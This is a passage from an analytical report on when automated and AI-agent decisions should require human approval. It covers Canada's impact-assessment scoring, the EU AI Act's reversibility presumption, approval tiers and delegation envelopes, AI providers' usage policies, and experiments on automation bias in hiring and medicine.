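The 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished impact levels by reversibility and duration. Decisions with little to no impact were "reversible and brief", and those with very high impact were "irreversible and perpetual". The 2026 version instead says that the levels "also vary" with duration, reversibility, the system's context and the risk from its data.

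In practice, this demotes reversibility less than it seems to. The four labels and their cut-offs are the same in both versions, and the impact questions still cover reversibility. The November 2024 draft of the directive still describes Level III effects as difficult to reverse. The impact area's share of the points fell only from 33% (42 out of 126) to 31% (52 out of 169).

The new description is arguably more accurate, because the points never guaranteed that a Level II decision was reversible. It also avoids assuming that serious effects are permanent and minor ones brief, a pattern that the delayed salary and lost temporary post described at the start do not fit. But the change removes a clear principle. In 2024, an expert reviewing a Level II system with permanent effects could point out that the result contradicted the published meaning of the level. Under the 2026 guide, that expert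 has less to rely on, although the definitions in the directive may still help.

### Unknown answers

A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is incautious for risk questions, because the department records the lowest available risk score.

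Suppose a system would score 90 points, or 53%, if the department knew everything about it. That puts it at Level III. If the department can't answer three questions and the score drops by six points as a result, the system has 84 points, just under 50%, and falls to Level II. The department is then allowed to let the system decide alone because it knows less about the system. Permanent effects are likely to be among the unknowns, since organisations seldom learn what happened to the people they refused.

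The timing of the assessment provides some protection. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase, when many answers will be missing, and again before the system goes into use. They must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also recommends a team with several kinds of expertise. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often ran the earlier assessments. Technical staff may not know how a decision affects someone's legal rights.

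A better rule would be to calculate two scores, one assuming the lowest risk for every unknown answer and one assuming the highest. If both scores give the same level, the unknown answers don't affect the result. If they give different levels, the department could apply the stricter requirements until it finds the answers. This would add work for some harmless systems, mainly those near a cut-off.

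### Hiring by the government

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers hiring for the federal public service. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives appointments to the public service as an example of an administrative decision. It also lists AI tools that screen résumés or assess skills to select candidates for interview.

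The directive requires an assessment even when an officer makes the final decision, if software gives the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation at any point in the process. That would include a ranking like the one described earlier, in which recruiters never reach most of the files. Software that only applies a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18, is out of scope because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement. A program that automatically rejects people may therefore be exempt, even though one that only advises is covered. This makes sense if the aim is to examine the use of software in matters of judgement, but someone rejected because of a wrongly recorded birthdate would have to use the ordinary appeal procedure.

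The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has used the process on its own hiring. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* describes a pilot with Knockri, whose software assesses skills from recorded interviews, for candidates applying to administrative and executive posts.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and does not cover private employers. Within government, it covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, or have significantly changed since. For systems in scope, whether a person must make each hiring decision depends on the level.

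### Reversibility in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act considers many of the same factors without giving them points. It imposes duties on high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including recruitment, decisions about promotion and dismissal, and some uses in courts. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add a use if it falls within an area already in the annex, such as employment or essential services, and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed.

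The Commission compares the risks using eleven criteria in Article 7(2). Several concern the system, including its purpose, how widely people use it, the data it processes, how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it. Others concern the harm already reported and the harm that could occur. The Commission must also consider whether people can realistically opt out and whether they have much less power than the deployer. Job applicants usually can't realistically opt out, and they usually have much less power. The Commission also considers the expected benefits and any protection that other EU laws already provide.

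Article 7(2)(i) concerns how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. It adds a presumption that an outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights is not easily reversible. For example, the annex covers risk assessment and pricing for health insurance but doesn't expressly mention claims. Suppose the Commission considered adding software that decides private health insurance claims. An insurer might argue that errors are easy to reverse because it can pay a wrongly refused claim within a day. If refusals harm patients' health, the Commission could not accept that argument.

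The presumption therefore decides a question that Canada leaves to the department filling in the form. Access to social security is among the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so if an underpaid benefit interfered with that right, the Commission could not call the outcome easily reversible just because the money could be paid later. Under a related criterion, Article 7(2)(k), the Commission must consider what redress people already have, excluding claims for damages. The prospect of damages is therefore not a reason to leave a use off the list, which fits the distinction between undoing a harm and paying for it.

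But reversibility is only one of eleven criteria, and the Act gives none of them a fixed weight, so the Commission could find an outcome hard to reverse and still leave the use off the list. The presumption also applies only after someone has established an adverse impact. Because it treats all such outcomes alike, it can't help a deployer decide whether a wrongful detention needs more checking than a wrongful rejection for a training course. A rule that distinguished between such outcomes would be more useful for setting priorities, but it would also give providers more room to argue that their system's errors were reversible.

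Once a use is on the list, Article 14 generally requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The presumption does not require a person to make any decision, unlike Canada's Levels III and IV, which require a person to make the final decision. The presumption has little direct effect on recruitment, which is already on the list. It would matter if the Commission considered removing recruitment from the list, because the Act requires the Commission to consider the same criteria before removing a use.

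### Scoring single actions

Canada and the EU both classify a system or its use as a whole, which is awkward when one system can take actions with very different consequences. A hiring agent that reads résumés, drafts messages, sends rejections and closes vacancies would get a single level under the Canadian questionnaire. At Level II, it could send rejections without a person deciding on them. At Level III, a person would have to make the final decision, but the level alone would not show which of these actions the agent should stop for.

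An alternative is to grade each action. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, take Feng and colleagues' five user roles, which range from operator to observer, and add five levels of agency. These levels describe what the agent can see and affect. At the first level, the agent works only with the information it receives. At the second, it can also use safe local tools, such as a program that finds missing fields in a form. At the third, it can read outside sources but can't change them. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

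This scheme scores the reversibility of the action itself, whether or not the system's design requires a person to approve it. A manager's approval may prevent a wrong payment, but once the money has gone it is just as hard to recover as if nobody had approved it. An organisation therefore cannot show that an action is reversible by saying that a person signs off on it. An agent that saves a draft without approval has still done something reversible.

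Designers can also change the action itself. In what Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent saves a provisional record, and the official record changes only after a separate step. A hiring agent could place rejections in a pending list for three days before any email goes out. A recruiter who finds a mistake in that time can delete the entry, so the applicant never receives the rejection. Staging delays the process for everyone, and it helps only if someone looks at the list during the pending period.

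Grading an action can be hard, as the paper's two examples show. In one, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the responsible unit. The paper treats these emails as reversible because the recipients can correct a mistake. That is reasonable when a colleague gets the wrong invoice and can forward it, but an applicant who receives a wrongful rejection can't correct it, even though the agent used the same email tool. The grade therefore has to reflect who receives the message and its content.

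The other example matches people's projects with public funding. An agent converts the funding rules into code and saves them to a database without anyone approving each rule. The paper places this at the fourth level, where changes are easy to undo, but later refers to the risk of "irreversible rule generation". Both descriptions can be right, the first about the database record and the second about its effects. An official can replace a faulty rule in minutes, but a small charity that the rule wrongly excluded may already have missed the deadline. A grade based only on how easily the database can be corrected would ignore that harm and be too low.

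Safin and Balta acknowledge that their scheme is qualitative and that two examples can't show how well it works elsewhere. The scheme has no equivalent of Canada's cut-offs, so two designers could grade the same action differently.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published similar guidance, the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It advises organisations to consider how reversible an agent's actions are when they assess its risks, and to limit the tools and data the agent can use. It also recommends that they define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, for example before irreversible actions such as payments. Unlike Canada's directive, the framework doesn't derive these checkpoints from a total score.

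The table below applies this approach to the hiring agent. The last column shows why the state of the employer's records is not enough.

| Action | Undoing it in the records | What may remain for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Score a résumé | Delete or replace the score | No interview, if the recruiter never opened the file |
| Save a rejection as a draft | Delete the draft | Nothing, if someone finds the error in time |
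| Send the rejection | Send a correction | The applicant may have accepted a worse job |
| Appoint someone else | Usually requires removing that person | The post is gone |

Action-level scoring can understate the risk of agents in the top row. Safin and Balta consider a read-only agent suitable for high autonomy even under strict rules, because it can't alter official records and so has little scope for serious mistakes. This is convincing for their example of an agent that summarises new legislation for staff, but less so for the earlier example of 500 ranked applicants, where the recruiter reads only the top 50 files, even though every score is easy to delete. An approval gate before the rejection email would come too late to help, because the recruiter would be approving rejections for people whose applications she had not read.

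Assessing the whole system is better for finding this kind of effect, because the assessor can examine what happens to everyone who enters the process. Grading individual actions is better for deciding where the agent should stop. An employer that only assesses the system may learn that its hiring process is risky without knowing where to require human review. If it only grades actions, it may require review of the email but overlook the ranking.

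## When an AI agent may act without approval

If a person had to approve everything an AI agent did, the agent would save little time, and the person would make mistakes too. An organisation therefore has to choose which actions require approval. A rough calculation can help by showing how stakes, reversibility and the quality of the reviewer together affect that choice.

### When review is worth its cost

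Suppose an agent is about to reject a job applicant. The employer can let it go ahead or have a recruiter check the file first. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the rejection is wrong | 0.05 |
| L | Loss from a wrong rejection | $20,000 |
| q | Chance that someone later notices and corrects the error | 0.02 |
| r | Share of the loss that the correction restores | 0.5 |
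| d | Share of errors that the recruiter catches | 0.5 or 0.05 |
| c | Cost of one review | $15 |
| f | Share of right rejections that the recruiter wrongly overturns | 0.05 |
| M | Loss from each right rejection overturned | $2,000 |

Without review, errors cause an average loss of p·L per rejection before any later correction. Later correction restores an average share q·r of that loss, so the expected loss is p·L·(1 − q·r), or $990 in this example. Review prevents a share d of this expected loss.

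Review also costs something. The recruiter's time costs c for every file, whether or not it contains an error. The recruiter also overturns some rejections that were right, with probability (1 − p)·f, and each of these costs M, mainly because colleagues spend time interviewing someone unsuitable. Review before the rejection goes out is therefore worthwhile when

p·d·L·(1 − q·r) > c + (1 − p)·f·M

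Review costs $110 per rejection, so it breaks even when the recruiter catches about 11% of errors. If she catches half, review saves $495 per rejection before that cost is subtracted. If she catches one in twenty, it saves only $49.50.

A recruiter who catches 5% of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct rejections does no better than someone picking files at random. If she catches 5% of the errors but overturns only 0.5% of the correct rejections, the cost drops to $24.50 and the review is just about worth the money. An employer needs to know both rates, and neither can be calculated from the total number of overturned rejections alone.

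Even if review costs more than it saves, that is not a good reason to let the agent act alone. The expected loss per rejection is high either way, at $990 without review and about $940 with review by the weaker recruiter. The employer could give her more time for each file, or stop using the agent for rejections.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on whose losses count. If the employer can easily find another good candidate, a wrong rejection may cost it only $1,000. Review by even the better recruiter then saves the employer about $25 per file, well below the $110 cost. An employer that counts only its own losses will therefore skip a review that would be worthwhile if the applicant's loss were included. This is a good argument for requiring review by law or contract.

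### What the calculation leaves out

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. If the agent wrongly rejects 2% of one group and 17% of another, and the second group makes up a fifth of applicants, the average is 5%. The formula's result is then the same as if every applicant faced a 5% risk.

People may also be owed a fair process even when the decision is right. An employee facing dismissal, for example, can reasonably expect to hear the reasons and to reply. If the employer skips these steps and the dismissal is justified, the formula includes no loss.

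Some losses, such as a month in custody or missing the first weeks with a newborn, have no sensible price. An organisation can still enter a number for L, but whoever picks that number largely decides the result. It is more honest to require a person's approval for these decisions and use the calculation only for less serious ones.

The formula also treats the errors a reviewer catches as typical of all errors. Reviewers may catch mostly obvious errors, which the applicant might have noticed anyway, so review would save less than it appears to. Finally, employers seldom know p because they don't find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

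### The value of waiting

An organisation can often wait until it knows more before approving or refusing an action. Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, for decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), showed that when development is permanent and better information may arrive later, developing now gives up the chance to use that information. This loss counts against developing now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Similarly, Claude Henry showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

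In a hypothetical case, an employer is considering dismissing an employee over a poor performance rating that has a 20% chance of being wrong. The dismissal gains the employer $10,000 if the rating is right and causes a loss of $30,000 if it is wrong. The employer can also wait a month, at a cost of $1,000, and learn whether the rating is right.

Dismiss now: 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $30,000 = $2,000

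Wait, then dismiss only if the rating is right: 0.8 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $7,000

Dismiss now, if a wrong dismissal could be undone free of charge: 0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000

An agent instructed to act whenever the expected value is positive would dismiss the employee immediately, for an expected gain of $2,000. Waiting would be worth $5,000 more. If someone could detect and fully undo a wrong dismissal at no cost, waiting would be worth $1,000 less than acting immediately. Waiting is better if later corrections would restore less than about 83% of the loss on average.

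The month is useful only if someone investigates. If the employer discovers half of the wrong ratings in that time, waiting is worth $4,000, which is still better than acting now. If it discovers none, waiting is worth $1,000 and the employer makes the same mistake a month later.

Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example when a stroke patient's scan sits in a queue. An agent that is unsure about such a scan should alert a radiologist at once. The argument for waiting is much stronger with dismissals, because an employer can usually keep someone employed for another month at a modest cost.

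### Making errors easier to notice and undo

An organisation can also reduce the need for review by raising q, the chance that someone notices and corrects an error, or r, the share of the loss that the correction recovers. Because the two are multiplied, raising one may achieve little while the other is low. In the hiring example, the expected loss without review changes as follows.

| Change | q | r | Expected loss per rejection |
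|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.5 | $990 |
| Better remedy only | 0.02 | 0.9 | $982 |
| Better detection only | 0.3 | 0.5 | $850 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.9 | $730 |

A generous remedy is worth $8 per rejection if almost nobody learns of the error.

Notice mainly makes errors more likely to be found. If an employer tells an employee that her low rating is based on twelve months of output, she can point out that she was on leave for four of them. She can't do this if the employer only tells her that her performance was below expectations. Notice before the decision takes effect also makes errors easier to fix, because the employer can correct the rating before she loses her job. Notice helps job applicants less, since they don't know how the employer assessed everyone else.

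A holding period, such as the pending list for rejections described earlier, raises r by delaying a decision's effects. It can also raise q if the people on the list know they can object. But applicants may turn down other work while they wait.

Provisional decisions let an agent act usefully without committing anyone. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. The agent may reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller, but it needs approval to buy an international ticket. If nobody approves, it releases the reservation. An employer could similarly suspend an employee on full pay instead of dismissing her, and an insurer could cover the first two weeks of rehabilitation while a clinician considers the rest. Each of these measures needs an end date, because an unreviewed suspension can become a dismissal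 in practice.

Checking a sample of rejections raises q only a little for each applicant, but it is more valuable for finding patterns. If a recruiter rereads 5% of the rejected files and recognises half the errors in them, the check directly finds only 2.5% of all errors. But if the agent misreads foreign qualifications and this causes one in ten rejections, a random sample of 50 rejected files has an over 99% chance of including at least one such case. The employer can then search all the rejected files for the same fault. If a fault causes only one in a hundred rejections, the chance falls to about 40%, so small samples can miss rare problems. The sample also has to include files on which the agent was very confident, and the recruiter should read it before the employer fills the post.

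### Delegation envelopes

The organisation must still define what the agent may do alone. Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions authorised in advance a delegation envelope. An action lies inside the envelope if it fits the task, rests on evidence the organisation accepts, follows a permitted procedure, and falls within the agent's authority. The agent can act alone inside the envelope but must ask at its boundary. Outside it, the agent must refer the matter to someone or do nothing.

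The AI travel agent may act without approval only on domestic trips in the same cabin, with a fare increase of up to 200. It must also use the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old. A cheap ticket chosen under last year's policy would therefore need approval, even if the itinerary were sensible.

An agent can rarely be certain that an action meets all four conditions, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version based on probability:

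Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

R is the severity of the action, and α is the confidence the agent needs, which stays the same or rises with severity. Requiring that confidence for all four conditions together is stricter than requiring it for each one separately. If an agent is 97% sure of each condition and its doubts about them are independent, it is about 89% sure of all four. That may be enough to draft a rejection, but sending one may require more confidence.

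The paper does not specify how to set α, but the review formula offers one way. Counting any failure of the four conditions as an error, we can solve for the highest error rate at which review is not worth its cost:

p* = (c + f·M) / (d·L·(1 − q·r) + f·M)

The required confidence is 1 − p*. The table uses the hiring figures with the better recruiter. In the last column, someone notices 90% of errors, and correcting them recovers 90% of the loss.

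| Loss from an error | Confidence needed if errors are rarely corrected | Confidence needed if most are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 89.4% | 60.3% |
| $20,000 | 98.9% | 94.3% |
| $200,000 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Reversibility matters a lot for the less serious decisions and very little for the most serious ones. The method also gives the agent more freedom when its reviewer is worse. With the weaker recruiter, the confidence the agent needs to act without approval drops from 98.9% to 89.4% for a $20,000 loss. To avoid this, an organisation should set the threshold using the review it could reasonably provide, even if its present reviewers fall short.

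Any confidence threshold is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of its own confidence. If an agent is right 90% of the time when it reports 99%, it makes ten times as many errors as the organisation expects. Checking a sample of its decisions can reveal this. Armesto and Kolb also suggest rewording the instructions slightly to see whether the agent changes which actions it takes without approval. If it would send a rejection under one wording and ask first under another, the boundary isn't reliable.

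Safe steps can also add up to an unsafe result. Armesto and Kolb give the example of someone who may draft a payment instruction and may approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. Their framework therefore allows limits on whole sequences of actions, including their cumulative risk. In hiring, an employer could use such a limit to let the agent score every file but require a recruiter to read a sample of the lowest-ranked ones, which would otherwise go unread, before the vacancy closes.

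The framework is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb have not tested it on a new deployed system. They point out that "authorised" means only that an action follows the organisation's policy, which may be unfair.

### Approval tiers in practice

Most organisations will find a few fixed tiers easier to run than a probability threshold. The AWS guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk actions while informing an operator, and needs explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. Informing an operator helps only if the operator has time to intervene or can undo the action afterwards, so it is a poor safeguard for a rejection email.

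*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) is stricter. It sets separate tiers for what an agent may do alone, what it may only propose, and what it may never do. In its example, an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge may read the chart and compare medication lists alone, and may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. It may never sign the discharge order, change standing medication orders or send the instructions to the patient. If information is missing from the chart for two hours, the agent must stop.

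Arora and colleagues also propose that a team justify using an agent before building one. Their grounds for rejecting an agent, whatever its advantages, include irreversible or high-stakes actions. Hospital discharge is high-stakes, yet they approve the discharge agent. This is consistent only because a clinician takes the consequential steps, so the case for this agent depends heavily on how carefully the clinician reads its drafts. They developed the scheme with two senior practitioners and have not yet tested it on real systems.

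Approval tiers also need a rule for when no reviewer responds. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. For a job rejection, the safe default is not to send it. Doing nothing may be the most harmful option when a patient needs urgent treatment, so an insurer would do better to approve the treatment by default.

### Why refusals need more review than approvals

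Under a refusal rule, a system may grant a request on its own, but only a person may refuse it. Wrong refusals and wrong approvals often cause very different losses, and the review formula shows this difference. Suppose software decides requests for physiotherapy that costs an insurer $1,500, and a wrong refusal costs the patient $10,000 in lost wages and slower recovery. The software is wrong 5% of the time, whether it approves or refuses. A reviewer costs $15 per case, catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of right decisions. This example ignores later corrections.

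| | Reviewing a refusal | Reviewing an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from errors caught | $250 | $37.50 |
| Cost, including right decisions overturned | $86.25 | $490 |

Reviewing refusals is worthwhile, but reviewing approvals does more harm than good, because a reviewer who wrongly overturns an approval creates a wrongful refusal, the error the insurer most needs to avoid. The chance to correct errors later would widen this difference, since the insurer can audit treatments it has paid for but may never hear again from a patient it refused.

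Some US states have written versions of this rule into health insurance law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models includes a limited version. The policy normally requires human review of consequential recommendations, but it allows software, without prior review, to pay an insurance claim, approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a health service or public benefit, provided the decision is wholly favourable to the person. If an insurer approves only ten of twenty sessions, someone must review the decision, so the insurer cannot present a partial refusal as an approval.

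The rule works badly when a benefit is scarce. An agent that gives one applicant the last interview slot has in effect rejected the others. Anthropic's exemption does not include hiring. Approvals can also do harm, for example when an insurer pays for an unnecessary operation, although the condition that a clinician ordered the care reduces that risk. People may also learn which false claims get automatic approval, so an organisation still needs to check a sample of its approvals for fraud.

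A rule that only a person may refuse a request can be evaded by leaving requests unanswered. If the organisation employs too few reviewers, difficult cases will wait indefinitely, with the same effect on the patient as a refusal. A deadline after which the request is granted would prevent this and give the organisation a reason to hire enough reviewers.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google require

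Customers accept Anthropic's rules as part of its terms, and other model providers have similar rules. Anthropic's current policy applies from 12 November 2026, according to the law firm Marks & Clerk's article *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) apply from 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and shorter, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* add restrictions for developers who build on Gemini models.

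| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | No automation of high-stakes actions without human review | Prior review of recommendations on screening, ranking, hiring, pay, evaluation and dismissal | No automated decisions with a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision |
| Medicine | Same rule; a licensed professional must be involved in tailored advice that requires a licence | Prior review of recommendations on diagnosis, treatment, triage and coverage | Same rule; no clinical use or medical advice through the Gemini services |
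| Law | Same rules as for medicine | Prior review of individual legal advice and of recommended outcomes in civil, administrative and arbitral cases; no use for criminal justice decisions | Same rule as for employment |
| Who reviews | A licensed professional for licensed advice; otherwise not specified | A qualified person with authority to change the output | Not specified |
| Who must comply | Users of OpenAI's services | Anyone who submits inputs, including through other companies' products | Users of Google products that refer to the policy |

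The policies differ in what triggers a review. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) restricted the automation of high-stakes "decisions", whereas the 2026 version refers to "actions" and includes transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone. The newer wording suits agents better, because an agent may send a rejection or file a court document without anyone calling that step a decision. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* also tells ChatGPT Agent users not to automate investment transactions such as stock trades. This restriction is closer to the prohibited tier described above.

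Anthropic's review requirement applies earlier, when the AI makes a recommendation. Its list expressly includes ranking candidates, so it covers an employer whose recruiter reads only the top 50 of 500 files. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the ranking before using it to carry out a decision. It is hard to see how a recruiter could do that without looking at any of the other 450, though Anthropic sets no minimum. Under OpenAI's and Google's wording, the employer could argue more easily that the software only sorted the files and a person made every decision.

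Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also differ on what the reviewer must do. Anthropic requires someone with relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one, to review the recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it or is used to carry out a decision. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the individual concerned must be told that AI was used. OpenAI requires "human review" but does not define it or say when it must happen. Google's "human supervision" is looser still, and an employer might claim to satisfy it by having a manager monitor weekly totals.

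Google's rule covers only detrimental decisions, so it allows favourable ones without human review. In this it resembles a rule that requires review only for refusals. OpenAI's policy makes no exception for favourable decisions. Read literally, it requires human review even when an insurer's software approves a treatment, if the approval materially affects the patient.

Google's terms for developers using the Gemini services are stricter on medicine than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. They bar clinical use and medical advice, even if a doctor checks the output. OpenAI and Anthropic allow medical uses if a suitable person takes part. A hospital that gets a Google model under a different contract would have to check that contract.

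In law, Anthropic's requirements apply to recommendations but not to preparatory work. An arbitrator's assistant can have Claude summarise the exhibits, but a qualified person must review any outcome Claude proposes. Anthropic bans using Claude to suggest whom to arrest, charge or sentence, even if a person would make the final decision. OpenAI allows law enforcement uses only if it reviews and approves them.

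Anthropic's high-risk requirements now apply to more businesses. Its August 2025 *Usage policy update* limited them to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so an employer could have argued that a ranking shown only to its recruiters was exempt. The current policy removes that argument because it applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). Marks & Clerk warn that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may also be exposed to what its users do with it.

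The providers can suspend or end a customer's access, but that does not give a rejected applicant the job or compensation. OpenAI can also exempt approved partners from its restrictions, Anthropic can adjust its restrictions for some government customers, and Google may make exceptions where public benefits substantially outweigh the harm. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, and Anthropic also monitors use. But a provider that can see a request to rank 500 applicants would generally need the employer's records to check whether a recruiter opened the files before the employer sent the rejections.

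## How well people review machine recommendations

A recruiter can review every rejection and still miss most of the wrong ones. Researchers have two main ways to measure how well people review recommendations. They include some advice they know is wrong and count how often reviewers follow it, or they show advice only in randomly chosen cases and compare the results with the rest.

Automation bias causes two types of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a recruiter rejects a strong applicant because of a low score. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software gave no warning, as when a recruiter overlooks a forged diploma that the software did not flag. Most experiments test errors of commission, which are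 easier to create in a laboratory.

### Recruiters and biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for interview. Each participant received a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people. Four applicants were qualified, and the fifth was not. Two of the qualified applicants appeared to be White men, and two appeared to be Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers had checked that the four qualified résumés were about equally good. They also wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves, which let them control how strongly these favoured one group.

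Anyone who picked three of the four qualified applicants had to pick more from one group than from the other. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White applicants | Chance that participants picked more White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Mostly White | 74% | 75% |
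| Only White | 100% | 90% |
| Mostly non-White | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-White | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups equally without AI, but when they saw its recommendations they largely reproduced its bias, whichever group it favored. The results for low-paid jobs were similar.

On these figures, a qualified White applicant's chance of an interview rose from about 75% to 95%, while an equally qualified non-White applicant's fell from about 75% to 55%. The 90% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten of the chosen applicants were White, because even a participant who followed the AI completely had to give the third place to someone it had not recommended.

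The design made the recommendations easy to accept. Because the four résumés were equally good, following the AI did not lower the quality of the shortlist, and using it to break a tie was reasonable. The study therefore shows that people did not correct a bias that was invisible in any single file, but not that they would pass over a clearly better applicant. Each participant saw only four sets of résumés, too few to notice a pattern, and the participants were members of the public recruited online. But even those who considered the recommendations poor often shifted their choices towards them.

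In 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), participants picked the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended, which suggests that some of them read carelessly. Wilson and colleagues excluded these trials, so their results describe the more attentive choices.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on hiring and lending decisions. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fair. The two groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias by nationality.

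The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, yet in an early account the EU Policy Lab (2024) said they "largely ignored AI advice". Both could be right, because if each decision was a choice between two people, someone who never looked at the advice would still agree with it about half the time. These professionals may therefore have deferred to the advice much less than the participants in the American study, but they were no better at filtering out discrimination. In interviews, many also put their company's interests ahead of fairness (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

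Better software may also make reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international skills test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to a summary by the management researcher Ethan Mollick quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). An employer that buys a more accurate system therefore shouldn't assume its recruiters will stay as alert as before.

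None of these experiments had managers review performance ratings, so the results may not carry over. A manager has usually watched the employee work for months and may know why her output fell, whereas a recruiter knows little beyond the file. But the manager may also dislike the employee or want to protect a budget. To run an experiment on ratings, researchers would need cases where they knew the right rating, which are hard to find outside jobs with easily measured output.

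### Doctors and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
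|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could hardly tell which radiologists were better reviewers.

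Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a similar trial with ChatGPT-4o in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model's advice. Half of the doctors received sound advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. The doctors with flawed advice scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the rest. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors with flawed advice scored only about 61% on the other three.

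The comparison group also had the model's help, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice greatly improved diagnoses, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any. The review also reports that junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong advice.

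Both the mammogram study and the trial in Pakistan used far more errors than a hospital would accept from a real product. This could exaggerate the harm per hundred patients, but it may also make reviewers look more alert than they would be in practice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered images. The participants missed about 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewing medical advice works similarly, doctors will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

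Recent screening trials are more encouraging. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other, software sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Digital Health*) reported 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. Radiologists in the software group did 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was similar. In follow-up results from 2026, there were 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds with the software and 1.76 without it, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

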